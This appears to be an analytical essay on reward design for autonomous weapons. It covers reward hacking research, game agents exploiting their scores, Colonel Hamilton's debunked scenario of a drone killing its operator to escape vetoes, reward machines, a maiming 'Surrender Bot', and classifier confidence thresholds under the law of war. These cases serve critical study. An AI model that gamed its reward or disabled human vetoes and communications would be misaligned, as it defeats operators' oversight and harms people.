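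*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, reviews several other air-combat rewards. In one, from Leuenberger and Wiering (2018), the agent gets 5 points for each bullet that hits and loses 25 if the opponent destroys it, and it takes five hits to destroy an aircraft. Apart from a small bonus for altitude, an agent that shoots down its opponent but loses its own aircraft therefore scores zero, the same as one that never fires and survives. The designers may not have meant to treat these outcomes as equally good.

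Toubman's own experiments address the effect of luck on rewards. He and his colleagues wanted computer-controlled aircraft that pilots could train against, and had two simulated fighters learn to defeat a third. The simplest reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but missiles sometimes miss. Suppose shots hit 80 percent of the time with one tactic and 10 percent of the time with another. The software becomes less likely to use the better tactic after the one shot in five that misses, and more likely to use the worse tactic after the one shot in ten that hits. These errors would average out over enough repetitions, but repetitions take computing time, and the software often changes its tactics before it has tried any of them enough.

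In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) based the reward on the probability of a kill instead of the outcome. During training, missiles reached their targets without destroying them, and the team that fired them was rewarded according to each missile's chance of success. Each later missile could earn only a share of the reward that was left. If the first missile had a 10 percent chance, it earned 0.1 and left 0.9. A second with an 80 percent chance then earned 80 percent of 0.9, or 0.72. The total of 0.82 equals the probability that at least one of the two would have destroyed the target.

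Agents trained on this reward did between 10 and 19.4 percent better than agents trained on the alternatives, depending on the enemy's tactics. In the experiments for Toubman's thesis, they won 71.5 percent of their fights after training, compared with 63.5 percent for agents that had learned from wins and losses alone. Toubman also tried a reward that combined wins and losses with expert ideas about saving time and missiles. Those agents won 62.5 percent, so adding the expert ideas did not help and may have hurt slightly.

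Luck could distort a reward more if the reward depended on identification. If a policy fires at a blurred figure who turns out to be a soldier, a reward for confirmed kills reinforces the shot just as strongly as if the identification had been clear. Scoring the decision on the information the system had when it fired would be better, and closer to the legal standard, which is what the commander could expect from the attack. But while Toubman's simulator could calculate a missile's chances from the distance it had flown, nobody has a comparable formula for the chance that a man in a field is a combatant. A reward based on the estimated chance of a kill is also still a kill count, and it trains an agent to kill more reliably, which was the purpose of Toubman's simulated enemies.

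### Reward hacking, defined and observed

An agent that learns from lucky hits is learning the wrong lesson by accident. In reward hacking, the agent learns exactly what the reward teaches, and the reward is wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two rewards, the proxy used in training and the true reward that the designers care about. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The two rewards are *hackable* if the system has two policies available, π and π′, for which

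J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ improves the score but makes the real result worse. If no switch between available policies does this, the rewards are *unhackable*.

The paper illustrates this with a household robot. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the robot gets one point per room cleaned. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns two points and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns one point and is worth 3. The robot can therefore raise its score by doing a less useful job. If the kitchen were worth 2 instead, cleaning more rooms would always be worth more, so counting rooms would be safe.

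The same arithmetic applies to targets. With three targets, a plain count of those destroyed is unhackable as long as no single target is worth more than the other two together. A radar that guides a whole air defence network is probably worth more than two trucks, so the count is hackable in that case. Weighting the targets helps if the weights are right.

Even the safe version of the robot's reward becomes hackable when policies can involve chance. With the kitchen worth 2, compare a robot that always cleans the attic with one that cleans the kitchen nine days out of ten and otherwise does nothing. On average, the proxy gives the attic robot 1 point a day for work worth 1, and the kitchen robot 0.9 points for work worth 1.8. The proxy therefore ranks the attic robot higher, though its work is worth less. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can choose any policy, including random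 ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

This is less of a problem for designers than it sounds, because the definition covers any harmful improvement that exists, even one that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the standard too strict to be useful and propose another. They start from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes among human drivers, but a system that optimises it can make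 commutes longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition.

The looser definition seems more practical for a weapon. No designer will find a kill count that matches the true aims of a war across every possible policy. But if somebody can define the true reward, tests could at least begin to show whether a system trained on a kill count does worse than the crews it would replace.

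*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of learning systems that surprised the people who built them. In one, Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II, rewarding them for damaging enemy units' health or shields. One army, the Protoss, has shields that grow back, so instead of finishing off Protoss units, the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again. The designers had rewarded damage as a step towards winning, but the agents could earn more reward by delaying the win. After the designers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

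The other example comes from NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return with it. Success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for succeeding would learn nothing, the same difficulty Lockheed Martin's team had with dogfights. Developers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises each time the player kills a monster, and also when the player collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

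The StarCraft agents resemble the Ukrainian units that attack disabled vehicles for points, except that the agents had no concept of wrongdoing. The comparison with weapons is limited because both agents exploited something that renews itself, and a drone that explodes on impact can't hit its target twice. A policy that controls many drones could, though, if it learned to damage vehicles and wait for repairs. A single drone is more likely to repeat the NetHack failure, taking the easy kills nearby and neglecting the difficult target that matters.

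### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

The most famous example of a military system hacking its reward is a scenario that never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described at a conference in London a drone assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator vetoed an attack, it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

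Hamilton presented this as the result of a simulation, and it spread widely as one, but it was a thought experiment. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that he later said he "mis-spoke" and that the scenario came from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real system behaves. But Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome", and that claim can be examined separately.

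Suppose a drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys and loses two points if it cuts off its operator. There are ten sites, and the operator vetoes strikes on three of them. If the drone obeys, it destroys seven sites and earns seven points. If it cuts off the operator, it destroys all ten and earns 10 − 2 = 8 points, so a drone that maximises its points will defy the veto.

A penalty of four would fix this case, because defiance would then earn only six. But if the operator vetoes five sites, obeying earns five points and defiance still earns six. A more careful operator vetoes more sites, so the drone gains more by getting rid of her. A single fixed penalty works only if it is larger than the most points that vetoes could take away. Deducting the two points for every vetoed site destroyed works better. In the original case, with three vetoed sites, defiance would then earn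 10 − 6 = 4.

The trainers in the story penalised killing the operator but not destroying the communications tower, so attacking the tower earned the full ten points. They could penalise that too, but they would have to think of every other way to stop an order from arriving. It would be simpler to give no points for vetoed sites, which removes the motive, or to make the veto a constraint that no number of points can outweigh.

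The arithmetic supports Hamilton's account of the drone's incentive. But the story takes for granted that the drone could act on it, which depends first on what information the drone has. It must link its lost points to the vetoes, the vetoes to a person or a tower, and that person or tower to a place it can attack. A system trained by trial and error could learn this only in a simulator where the drone could hit the operator and hitting her stopped the vetoes. The AlphaDogfight agent could not have learned it, because its simulation contained only two aircraft and its only actions were to move the flight controls and the throttle.

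A system built on a large language model might not need to make the discovery by trial and error, because it could already have learned from text what operators and radio towers do. Dharna and colleagues argue that such models have not eliminated reward hacking and can make it worse. This part of the story is therefore less far-fetched for some newer systems than for a typical reinforcement learner in 2023.

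The drone must also expect the attack on its operator to succeed. Suppose the attack works with probability q, the drone loses the two points either way, and it can always destroy the seven permitted sites. Attacking the operator then earns 7 + 3q − 2 points on average, which is more than seven only if q is above two thirds.

The story's most doubtful assumption is that the drone could fire without permission. The operator supposedly had the final say on every attack, yet the drone attacked her. The War Zone asked whether the system could rewrite its own limits, and why its designers relied on deducting points instead of blocking attacks on friendly forces outright. The outcome also depends on what the drone does when it receives no instructions. If silence counts as permission, cutting the link lets it attack all ten sites. If it needs a fresh approval for each site, cutting the link at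 the start means it can't attack any and scores minus two. If it first destroys the seven approved sites and then cuts the link, it scores five points, two fewer than it would get by obeying.

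## Mission effects as the objective

Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone earned a point for each missile site it destroyed. An air force usually attacks such sites so that its own aircraft can fly past safely. Safe passage is the mission effect, the change the air force wants in the military situation. If the air force scored the drone on that effect instead, the drone would get credit for any method that works, including methods that destroy nothing.

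Suppose a general wants helicopters to cross a valley between two and three in the morning, and an enemy air-defence radar covers the valley. Counting the missiles her staff fire at the radar measures activity, and counting wrecked radars measures destruction. The mission effect is that the radar cannot guide missiles at the helicopters during that hour. Winning the war depends on too many other things to be a useful score for one attack.

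Military writers use the word "effect" more broadly. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual on choosing targets, defines an effect as a change in the physical or behavioural state of a target, or of the system it belongs to, that results from an action or from another effect. Fire damage to a radar therefore counts as an effect. The manual's list of effects a commander may ask for includes "destroy", but also "delay", "suppress" and "influence".

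### From a commander's intent to a target

*Joint Publication 3-60* describes targeting as a cycle. The commander states what she wants to achieve and why. Her staff study the enemy's forces as a set of connected systems and look for targets they could act on to produce the effects she needs. They compare ways of acting on each target. The commander then sets priorities and assigns forces, and units plan and carry out the missions. Finally, the staff assess the results.

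In the valley, the staff would begin with the air defences as a whole. The manual's example of such a system includes early-warning radars, missile sites, airfields, guns and command posts. The staff might find that a second radar covers the same valley, so destroying only one would achieve nothing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that a target's "real importance lies in its relationship to other targets" and warn against "simply servicing a list of targets". A mission can hit the right target at the right time and still fail if planners state the effect badly.

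NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines the two kinds of measure that assessment needs. A *measure of performance* is a criterion for judging one's own side's actions, and shows whether a task was done. A *measure of effectiveness* is a criterion for judging changes in the enemy's behaviour or capability, or in the wider situation. In a strike on the radar, the first would show whether the missile hit, and the second whether the radar could guide anything at the helicopters. A kill count measures performance, but the American command in Vietnam used one as if it measured effectiveness.

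American analysts assess damage by estimating first the physical damage, then how well the target can still do its job, and finally the effect on the larger system. Physical damage and function are assessed separately because a radar with a hole in its roof may still work, while an undamaged one is useless without electricity. The estimate of function must include how long the enemy will need to repair or replace what was lost.

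NATO cautions that it is very difficult to determine accurately at the tactical level whether an attack has met a measure of effectiveness. It recommends leaving that judgement to the headquarters running the campaign and using indicators at lower levels. An autonomous weapon acts at the tactical level, so its objective will usually have to be an indicator of the effect, which is another proxy.

### Destroyed radars or silent minutes

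Suppose the designers of an autonomous system for the valley are choosing between two scores. The destruction score gives one point for each radar destroyed. The silence score gives one point for each minute between two and three o'clock when the radar gives its missile crews no usable picture, whether it is off, wrecked or jammed (blinded by radio noise).

The system can fire a missile, which destroys the radar seven times in ten and otherwise leaves it working. It can jam the radar, which blinds it for 50 minutes on average. Or it can patrol in plain view with weapons that threaten the radar, which persuades the crew to keep it off for 45 minutes on average. If the system does nothing, the radar works for the whole hour.

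| Action | Destruction score | Silence score |
|---|---|---|
| Fire a missile | 0.7 | 42 |
| Jam the radar | 0 | 50 |
| Patrol in view | 0 | 45 |
| Stand down | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximises the destruction score fires the missile, because jamming scores no higher than staying at base. A system that maximises the silence score jams the radar, or patrols if it has no jammer. Patrolling as a deterrent fits NATO's doctrine, which defines an engagement as action against a target "with intent to deter, damage or neutralize it".

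Timing also affects the two scores differently. A radar destroyed at four o'clock, after the helicopters have gone, adds one point to the destruction score and nothing to the silence score. If the enemy switches on a spare 15 minutes after losing the radar, the destruction score is still one, but the silence score is only 15.

However, the silence score does not always favour the gentler method. If the general needed a week of silence, no jammer could stay in the air that long, and destroying the radar might be the only option that scored well. The score also leaves out harm to people. A heavier bomb that would destroy the radar 95 times in 100 would score 57, seven minutes more than jamming, although it would kill the radar's crew and perhaps people in nearby houses. Cutting off the district's electricity might score 60, even if a hospital also lost power. Jamming beats the missile in the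 table because it works better, and the lives it spares add nothing to its score. As with the assignment formula, designers would have to account for those lives separately.

Silent minutes are also an imperfect proxy for a safe crossing. The ten minutes that the jammer misses could be the ten in which the helicopters are in range. The score also depends on how the system measures silence. If it does so by detecting the radar's signal, it will count a jammed radar as active, because the radar is still transmitting, and jamming will score nothing. A drone that has flown behind a hill, or whose receiver has broken, will record a full hour of silence even if the radar is transmitting throughout.

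### Delay, other causes and the enemy's choices

A radar's silence is an unusually convenient effect because it can be observed within the hour. The Joint Chiefs write that it may take "days, weeks, or months" to find out whether an effect has occurred, and longer to see its further consequences. A system in training would learn very slowly from rewards that arrived months after its actions.

Because the results of a strike can take time to learn, military analysts estimate them. They start with a prediction based on past strikes, then update it when they learn that a weapon has launched and again when it has hit. Designers could reward a system on similar estimates, much as Toubman rewarded simulated pilots for a missile's chance of success. But the Joint Chiefs add that estimates become less accurate the further they get from the direct result of the attack. They are therefore more accurate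 for physical damage, which a destruction score already covers, than for the effects that the damage is supposed to have.

It can also be hard to tell what caused an effect. *Joint Publication 3-60* describes a 2003 operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan, where an American-led task force wanted to deny the Taliban a sanctuary. Radio broadcasts warned civilians to keep away, a gunship killed eight fighters on the night of 16 September, and teams then brought in aid and medical care. Intelligence later indicated that the remaining fighters had orders to split into groups of two to five to avoid presenting a large target. The manual treats this as confirmation that the attack was effective. That may be right, but small groups are also harder to find, so the fighters may have adapted without giving up the area. The account also doesn't separate the effect of the gunship from that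 of the aid. The eight deaths were much easier to establish, but the task force's aim was to deny the Taliban the sanctuary.

Comparison with an ordinary night can help show how much the jamming achieved. If the radar's crew normally switch it off for 20 minutes in the hour, and jamming raises the total to 50, the jamming should earn 30 points for the 30 minutes it added. This works for a radar that the staff can watch for several weeks, but it would have been much harder in the Sami Ghar, where there was no identical valley to use for comparison.

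The hardest problem is that the enemy can choose how to respond. The patrol works because the crew are afraid of it. If it never fires, they may learn to ignore it, and the 45 minutes may shrink to ten. They may also keep the radar off until the helicopters are in the valley and then switch it on. Training against simulated crews that change their tactics would make the system harder to fool, but somebody has to guess which tactics real crews would think of. Jamming depends less on the crew's decisions, although they can move the radar or bring in another.

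### The dispute over effects-based operations

American officers had already argued about this in connection with human planners. *Effects-based operations* is a planning approach that starts from the effects a commander wants and works back to the actions that might produce them. In the United States, it came with elaborate methods for analysing an enemy as a "system of systems". General James Mattis, the head of US Joint Forces Command, rejected the approach in a memorandum of 14 August 2008, which Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations* (2008) reproduces. He announced in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* that his command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the idea or its vocabulary.

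Mattis's main objection was that nobody can predict a war well enough to plan this way. The enemy has free will, and planners would need knowledge of him that they cannot get. Trying to get it leads to larger staffs, more requests for information and more interference from headquarters. Mattis also thought the jargon was so confusing that subordinates could not tell what their commanders wanted.

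Mattis's chief example was Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006. Some Israeli officers had believed that precise air attacks on critical systems could immobilise an enemy with few or no ground troops. One Israeli general afterwards called the doctrine "a completely mistaken concept". But Mattis acknowledged that Israel performed poorly for several reasons, so the damage the doctrine did is as hard to determine as what the gunship achieved in Afghanistan.

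Defenders replied that he had described a distortion of the idea. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009), the original principles did not require perfect intelligence or discourage initiative, but people had misapplied them. Airmen quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won’t Do It* argued that the approach could have helped prevent the debacle in Iraq. It would have made planners name the outcome they wanted and consider what it required, whereas General Tommy Franks planned only for the main combat phase. An article in Small Wars Journal said that "no one individual can kill a concept". The Air Force did return to the approach, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* reports that a new doctrine manual strongly endorsed it.

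The defenders have a point about Iraq, where the question of what should follow the fighting was neglected. Their argument about distortion is weaker, because if large headquarters repeatedly make an idea cumbersome, that is a reason to distrust the idea, whatever its inventors intended.

The two sides are closer on targeting than on war in general. Mattis accepted that thinking about effects is useful against "closed systems" such as power grids and railways, where planners can measure the results. He also credited it with improving the assessment of attacks. Ten years later, *Joint Publication 3-60* still listed "effects-based" among its four principles of targeting. Blinding a radar for an hour is close to the effects Mattis accepted. Persuading its crew to switch it off is further away, and breaking an army's will to fight is further still, because he thought nobody could plan that with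 confidence. His criticism is a good reason to give an autonomous weapon a narrow effect that it can observe quickly, but not a reason to return to counting destroyed targets.

Mattis's remedy, that commanders explain their intent clearly and leave subordinates to use their initiative, would be difficult to apply to a machine. A lieutenant who hears that the helicopters have turned back will probably call off the attack on the radar without waiting for an order, but a program that scores the minutes the radar is silent will continue the attack until three o'clock.

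### Reward machines

Designers can write some of the missing intent into a *reward machine*, which divides a mission into stages and bases the reward on progress through them. It needs a list of stages, a list of events that the system can detect, and rules for how each event changes the stage. A simple one for the valley could look like this:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
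| Waiting | Radar comes on | Acting | 0 |
| Acting | Radar goes silent | Guarding | 0 |
| Guarding | Radar comes back on | Acting | 0 |
| Any of these | Helicopters are clear of the valley | Finished | 1 |
| Any of these | Helicopters turn back | Cancelled | 0 |

If the radar never comes on, the system can earn the full reward by waiting. Once the helicopters are clear or have turned back, attacking anything earns no further reward. A destruction score would still give a point for destroying the radar, because it does not depend on the stage of the mission.

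*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023) gives the formal version. A system in stage u that detects the set of events L moves to stage u′ = δᵤ(u, L) and receives the reward δᵣ(u, u′). In this paper, the reward is 1 for reaching the final stage and 0 for every other move.

In one example, a small drone has to confirm that a wanted man is in a compound. It finds the intercom, imitates the voice of one of his followers, searches two rooms until it recognises his face, and leaves the compound to send a confirmation signal to base. The drone is rewarded only for sending that signal, and nobody gets hurt. The training method learns a separate estimate of each action's value for each stage of the mission, and can update the estimates for all stages after every movement. So what the drone learns about crossing a room while searching for the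 man also helps it cross the room on its way out.

All of this depends on detecting the events correctly. Nodari and Cerutti tested how much errors matter in two simple simulated grid worlds, training ten agents in each until they always succeeded. They then corrupted event reports at random. When each report had a 30 percent chance of being corrupted, the success rate fell from 100 to 61 percent in the world where the agent had to press a button and find a cookie that appeared in one of two rooms. It fell only to 97 percent in the other, where a sign told the agent which symbol to collect and sometimes in which room.

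The smaller drop is more worrying for a weapon because all the failures behind it came from collecting the wrong symbol, while agents that failed to get the cookie had run out of time. An agent that misread the sign once could pursue the wrong goal to the end, even if every later report was correct. These agents had met no errors in training, so a system trained with errors might do better. But the errors in these tests were random, and an enemy would try to cause them at the worst moment.

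A reward machine can represent a purpose more fully than a count can, but it does not ensure that the purpose is good. A designer could just as easily make a sentry's death the event that completes a stage.

### A robot rewarded for surrender

Surrender looks like an ideal mission effect, since the enemy stops fighting and nobody has to die. Lieutenant Colonel Alan Schuller, a US Marine at the Naval War College's centre for international law, imagined a robot built to obtain it in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019). He called it "Surrender Bot". A country sends the robot into enemy-held buildings ahead of its troops, hoping to win with as few enemy deaths as possible and so make reconciliation easier after the war. The robot carries a powerful laser and learns, first in a laboratory and then in battle, which uses of the laser are best at making soldiers surrender.

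In Schuller's story, the robot is very successful. It usually kills a leader first if it can identify one. It kills some soldiers instantly and cuts off the legs of others. Sometimes it wounds a man so that his screams will persuade those near him to give up. Fixed rules prevent it from attacking anyone who has surrendered or is already wounded, but they don't prevent this cruelty, because the first wound is enough to frighten the others.

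An objective that does not reward killing can still reward cruelty. Suppose a robot faces six soldiers in a room, and it gets one point for each surrender and loses five for each death. If it calls on them to give up, two do, and it scores 2. If it kills their leader, the other five surrender, and it scores 5 − 5 = 0. If it maims one man, who survives, the other five surrender, and it scores 5. Raising the penalty for each death to 500 would not change the robot's choice, because maiming carries no penalty.

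Schuller's robot is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence that terror is the best way to obtain a surrender. Schuller also considers that the robot might learn to aim at the weapons in soldiers' hands, which might make them surrender without suffering. But the robot would choose this tactic only if it worked better than maiming, since its objective includes no other reason to prefer it.

The number of surrenders is also a poor measure of what the country wanted. NATO's doctrine notes that a change of attitude is unlikely to be measurable until it shows in behaviour. Soldiers who trust the other side to treat them fairly surrender in the same way as soldiers who have just heard a friend lose his legs. The difference may matter a great deal to reconciliation, but the robot receives the same reward for either surrender, long before any effect on reconciliation appears.

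Penalising wounds is the obvious fix, but it would require the designers to build a scale of suffering and decide how much is too much. In the example, a flat penalty of four points would reduce the score for maiming to 1 and make the call to surrender the highest-scoring option. However, that penalty would be the same for a grazed arm and a severed leg. The law prohibits using a lawful weapon in a manner intended to cause unnecessary suffering, and Schuller points out that lawyers can argue for hours about what is unnecessary. Even minor suffering can be unlawful if it serves no purpose, and terrible suffering can be a lawful result of an attack. He sees no established benchmark for weighing suffering.

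This is part of Schuller's wider argument that a machine's goals must be numerically quantifiable, at least for the foreseeable future. "Do not kill more than five civilians" meets that requirement if the machine can recognise civilians, but "do the right thing" does not, so designers can only replace it with numerical proxies. He compares this with online search. YouTube can count clicks if success means that people click on more videos, but if success means showing people what they *should* see, somebody first has to decide what that is and how to tell whether it has happened.

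Schuller based the requirement on a January 2018 conversation with machine-learning experts at OpenAI. It is now too strong as a general statement about AI, because people routinely give language models instructions in ordinary and even vague language. But developers still use numerical scores to train these models, and anyone testing a weapon needs to measure whether it follows its instructions. The requirement also does little to separate good goals from bad ones, since few goals are easier to quantify than a kill count. In Schuller's more hopeful example, an uncrewed submarine attacks an object when it identifies it as an enemy submarine with sufficient certainty. That goal is acceptable largely because there are so few civilians at the depths where submarines operate.

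Schuller considers two ways to restrain the surrender robot. Its designers could list everything it must not do, starting with blinding people, which a 1995 treaty on laser weapons already forbids. But a robot has no sense of decency, so they would have to assume it might do anything they left off the list. Alternatively, they could allow it only to kill instantly or to wait. That would prevent maiming, but it would also prevent the robot from shooting a rifle out of a soldier's hands. Schuller expects the robot would also be less likely to win with the fewest possible deaths, which was the reason for building it.

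## Deciding what may be attacked when identification is uncertain

Schuller's uncrewed submarine will seldom encounter civilians, but a drone over a town will detect them constantly, often as blurred figures who could be almost anyone. Engineers can measure how well a system discriminates, but good discrimination is neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with distinction, which is an obligation on the people who launch an attack.

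A pilot can lawfully drop an unguided bomb on an isolated ammunition depot, even though the bomb cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. An army that used software to attack school buses would break the law every time, even if the software recognised them perfectly. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues on similar grounds that distinction regulates how people use weapons, so a weapon's limited ability to recognise targets does not make it unlawful everywhere. The one exception it accepts is that nobody may use a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

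### The presumption of civilian status

Articles 50 and 52 of Additional Protocol I protect people and certain civilian buildings when there is doubt about whether they may be attacked, but neither specifies how much doubt is enough. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, describe the drafting in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The negotiators kept the word "presumed" for objects but changed it to "considered" for people, partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand. Nasu and Watts conclude that soldiers must act honestly on what they know but need not follow anything like a courtroom procedure. They also think Article 52's presumption does not cover vehicles or communications facilities.

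Under ICRC guidance, which Kobi Leins and Helen Durham quote in another Articles of War piece, attackers should be as certain as they reasonably can be in the circumstances, because hardly any attack would be lawful if the slightest doubt ruled it out. What is reasonable depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people.

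States interpret the rule differently. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on people applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information, according to the text in the treaty collection of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Britain added that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. Under Norway's manual, attackers weigh the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Under Australia's, a person whose status is in doubt simply gets the benefit of the doubt.

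The United States never joined the Protocol, and its 2015 Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no such presumption. The manual also said that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. In July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed this position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's chief lawyer, wrote in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, published by Just Security, that commanders could still make timely decisions in good faith.

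Nasu and Watts object that the new American wording goes further than the treaty, because it applies even when nobody is in doubt. Brian Cox, who has advised commanders on targeting, argues in Articles of War that doubt almost always exists and that lawyers cannot tell a commander how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, is less concerned. Arthur van Coller writes in Articles of War that, in Schmitt's view, an attacker must positively conclude that the target is lawful, but can do so with some uncertainty remaining.

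Cox's complaint is more serious for a machine than for a soldier. A soldier can judge that he is sure enough without giving a percentage, but a program that fires based on a confidence score needs a numerical threshold. The ICRC is right that the law does not provide this threshold, but any such program that fires has one, even if its designers never thought of it as a legal judgement. Part of the case for tolerating doubt is that a soldier who waits to be sure may be shot. That argument is weaker for an uncrewed drone, because waiting endangers only the drone unless nearby troops depend on it for protection.

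### What 95 percent accuracy means in a town

Suppose a drone watches a road and 1,000 people pass, of whom 20 are lawful targets. Its classifier, the software that classifies what the camera sees, correctly labels 95 percent of lawful targets and 95 percent of everyone else.

| Label | Lawful targets | Protected people |
|---|---|---|
| "Target" | 19 | 49 |
| "Protected" | 1 | 931 |

The classifier labels 68 people as targets and is right about 19 of them, or 28 percent. If the drone attacked all 68, it would attack 49 people the law protects.

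The cause is the *base rate*, the share of lawful targets among the people the drone sees. At 2 percent, protected people are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real targets. If half the people were lawful targets, 95 percent of those the same classifier labelled as targets would be lawful targets. A manufacturer could therefore test the classifier on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians, report the result honestly, and still badly mislead a buyer about how it would perform in a town.

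For nine in ten of its "target" labels on this road to be correct, the classifier could mislabel only about two of the 980 protected people. Its error rate for them would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

A second image might help. If its errors were independent of those in the first, about 18 lawful targets and two or three protected people would be labeled "target" both times, and the repeated label would be right 88 percent of the time. But errors often repeat. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of software that mistakes a mop for a rifle, and a mop will probably still look like a rifle a second later. Waiting to see whether the man holding it starts to clean a floor would be more informative than taking another image right away.

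### The confidence needed to fire

Designers can give a system a reason to hold fire by penalising mistakes. Suppose it earns 1 point for attacking a lawful target, loses c points for attacking a civilian, and scores zero if it stands down. If it believes with probability p that a person is a lawful target, firing earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so a system that maximises its score fires whenever its confidence is above that level. The apple-picking robot followed the same rule with c equal to 2, because it lost two points for an unripe apple.

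| Penalty c | Fires above | Civilians per 100 people attacked at that confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 10 | 91% | 9 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 |

A large penalty for killing civilians makes the system much more careful, but enough successful attacks will still outweigh the penalty for a mistake. Suppose the system gains one point for each lawful target it kills and loses 99 for each civilian. It attacks 1,000 people, to each of whom it correctly assigns a 99.5 percent probability of being a lawful target. On average it kills 995 lawful targets and five civilians and scores 995 − 495 = 500, compared with zero if it had attacked no one.

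Soldiers also make mistakes, and both the ICRC guidance and the Norwegian manual weigh the consequences of an error against other things. That is a fair reason to set the threshold below 100 percent, but a weaker defence of this formula, in which a valuable enough target can justify almost any doubt. If a lawful target is worth V points instead of 1, the threshold becomes c/(V + c). With a penalty c of 10, doubling the value of an infantryman from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 91 to 83 percent. If an enemy commander is worth 10, the threshold falls to 50 percent, and the system will fire at a man who is as likely to be a shopkeeper as the commander.

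This makes it risky to set priorities with points, as Ukraine does for its drone crews. A ministry might raise the value of infantrymen in this formula only to get more attacks on infantry, but the software would then also attack on less certain identifications. A separate minimum confidence that no target's value could lower would prevent that.

Requiring a minimum confidence is useful only if the system's confidence is accurate. A system is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of the people it rates 90 percent likely to be lawful targets really are. Suppose developers calibrate the classifier from the road example on a test set in which half the people are soldiers. It assigns 95 percent confidence whenever it labels someone a target, which is correct for the test set. On the road it still assigns 95 percent, although it is right only 28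 percent of the time.

With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91 percent, so the system, which reports 95 percent, fires at all 68 people. It earns 19 points and loses 490. The designers' penalty would have prevented the attack if the system had reported the true figure of 28 percent. A penalty of 99 would raise the threshold to 99 percent and prevent this attack, but it would not stop a system that wrongly reported 99.9 percent.

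Developers can correct for this only if they know the true mix, as with a lopsided archive of training images. The enemy can also interfere. The ICRC lists hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. A calibration test on a firing range does not measure most of these.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

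On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The fullest account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), originally a New York Times report. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would pick the exact target, "most likely propane tanks".

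Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones that had not exploded and photographed a small computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its Jetson Orin, a model anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The information about that drone's computer comes from Ukrainian officials, who say it was unencrypted and contained images of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise.

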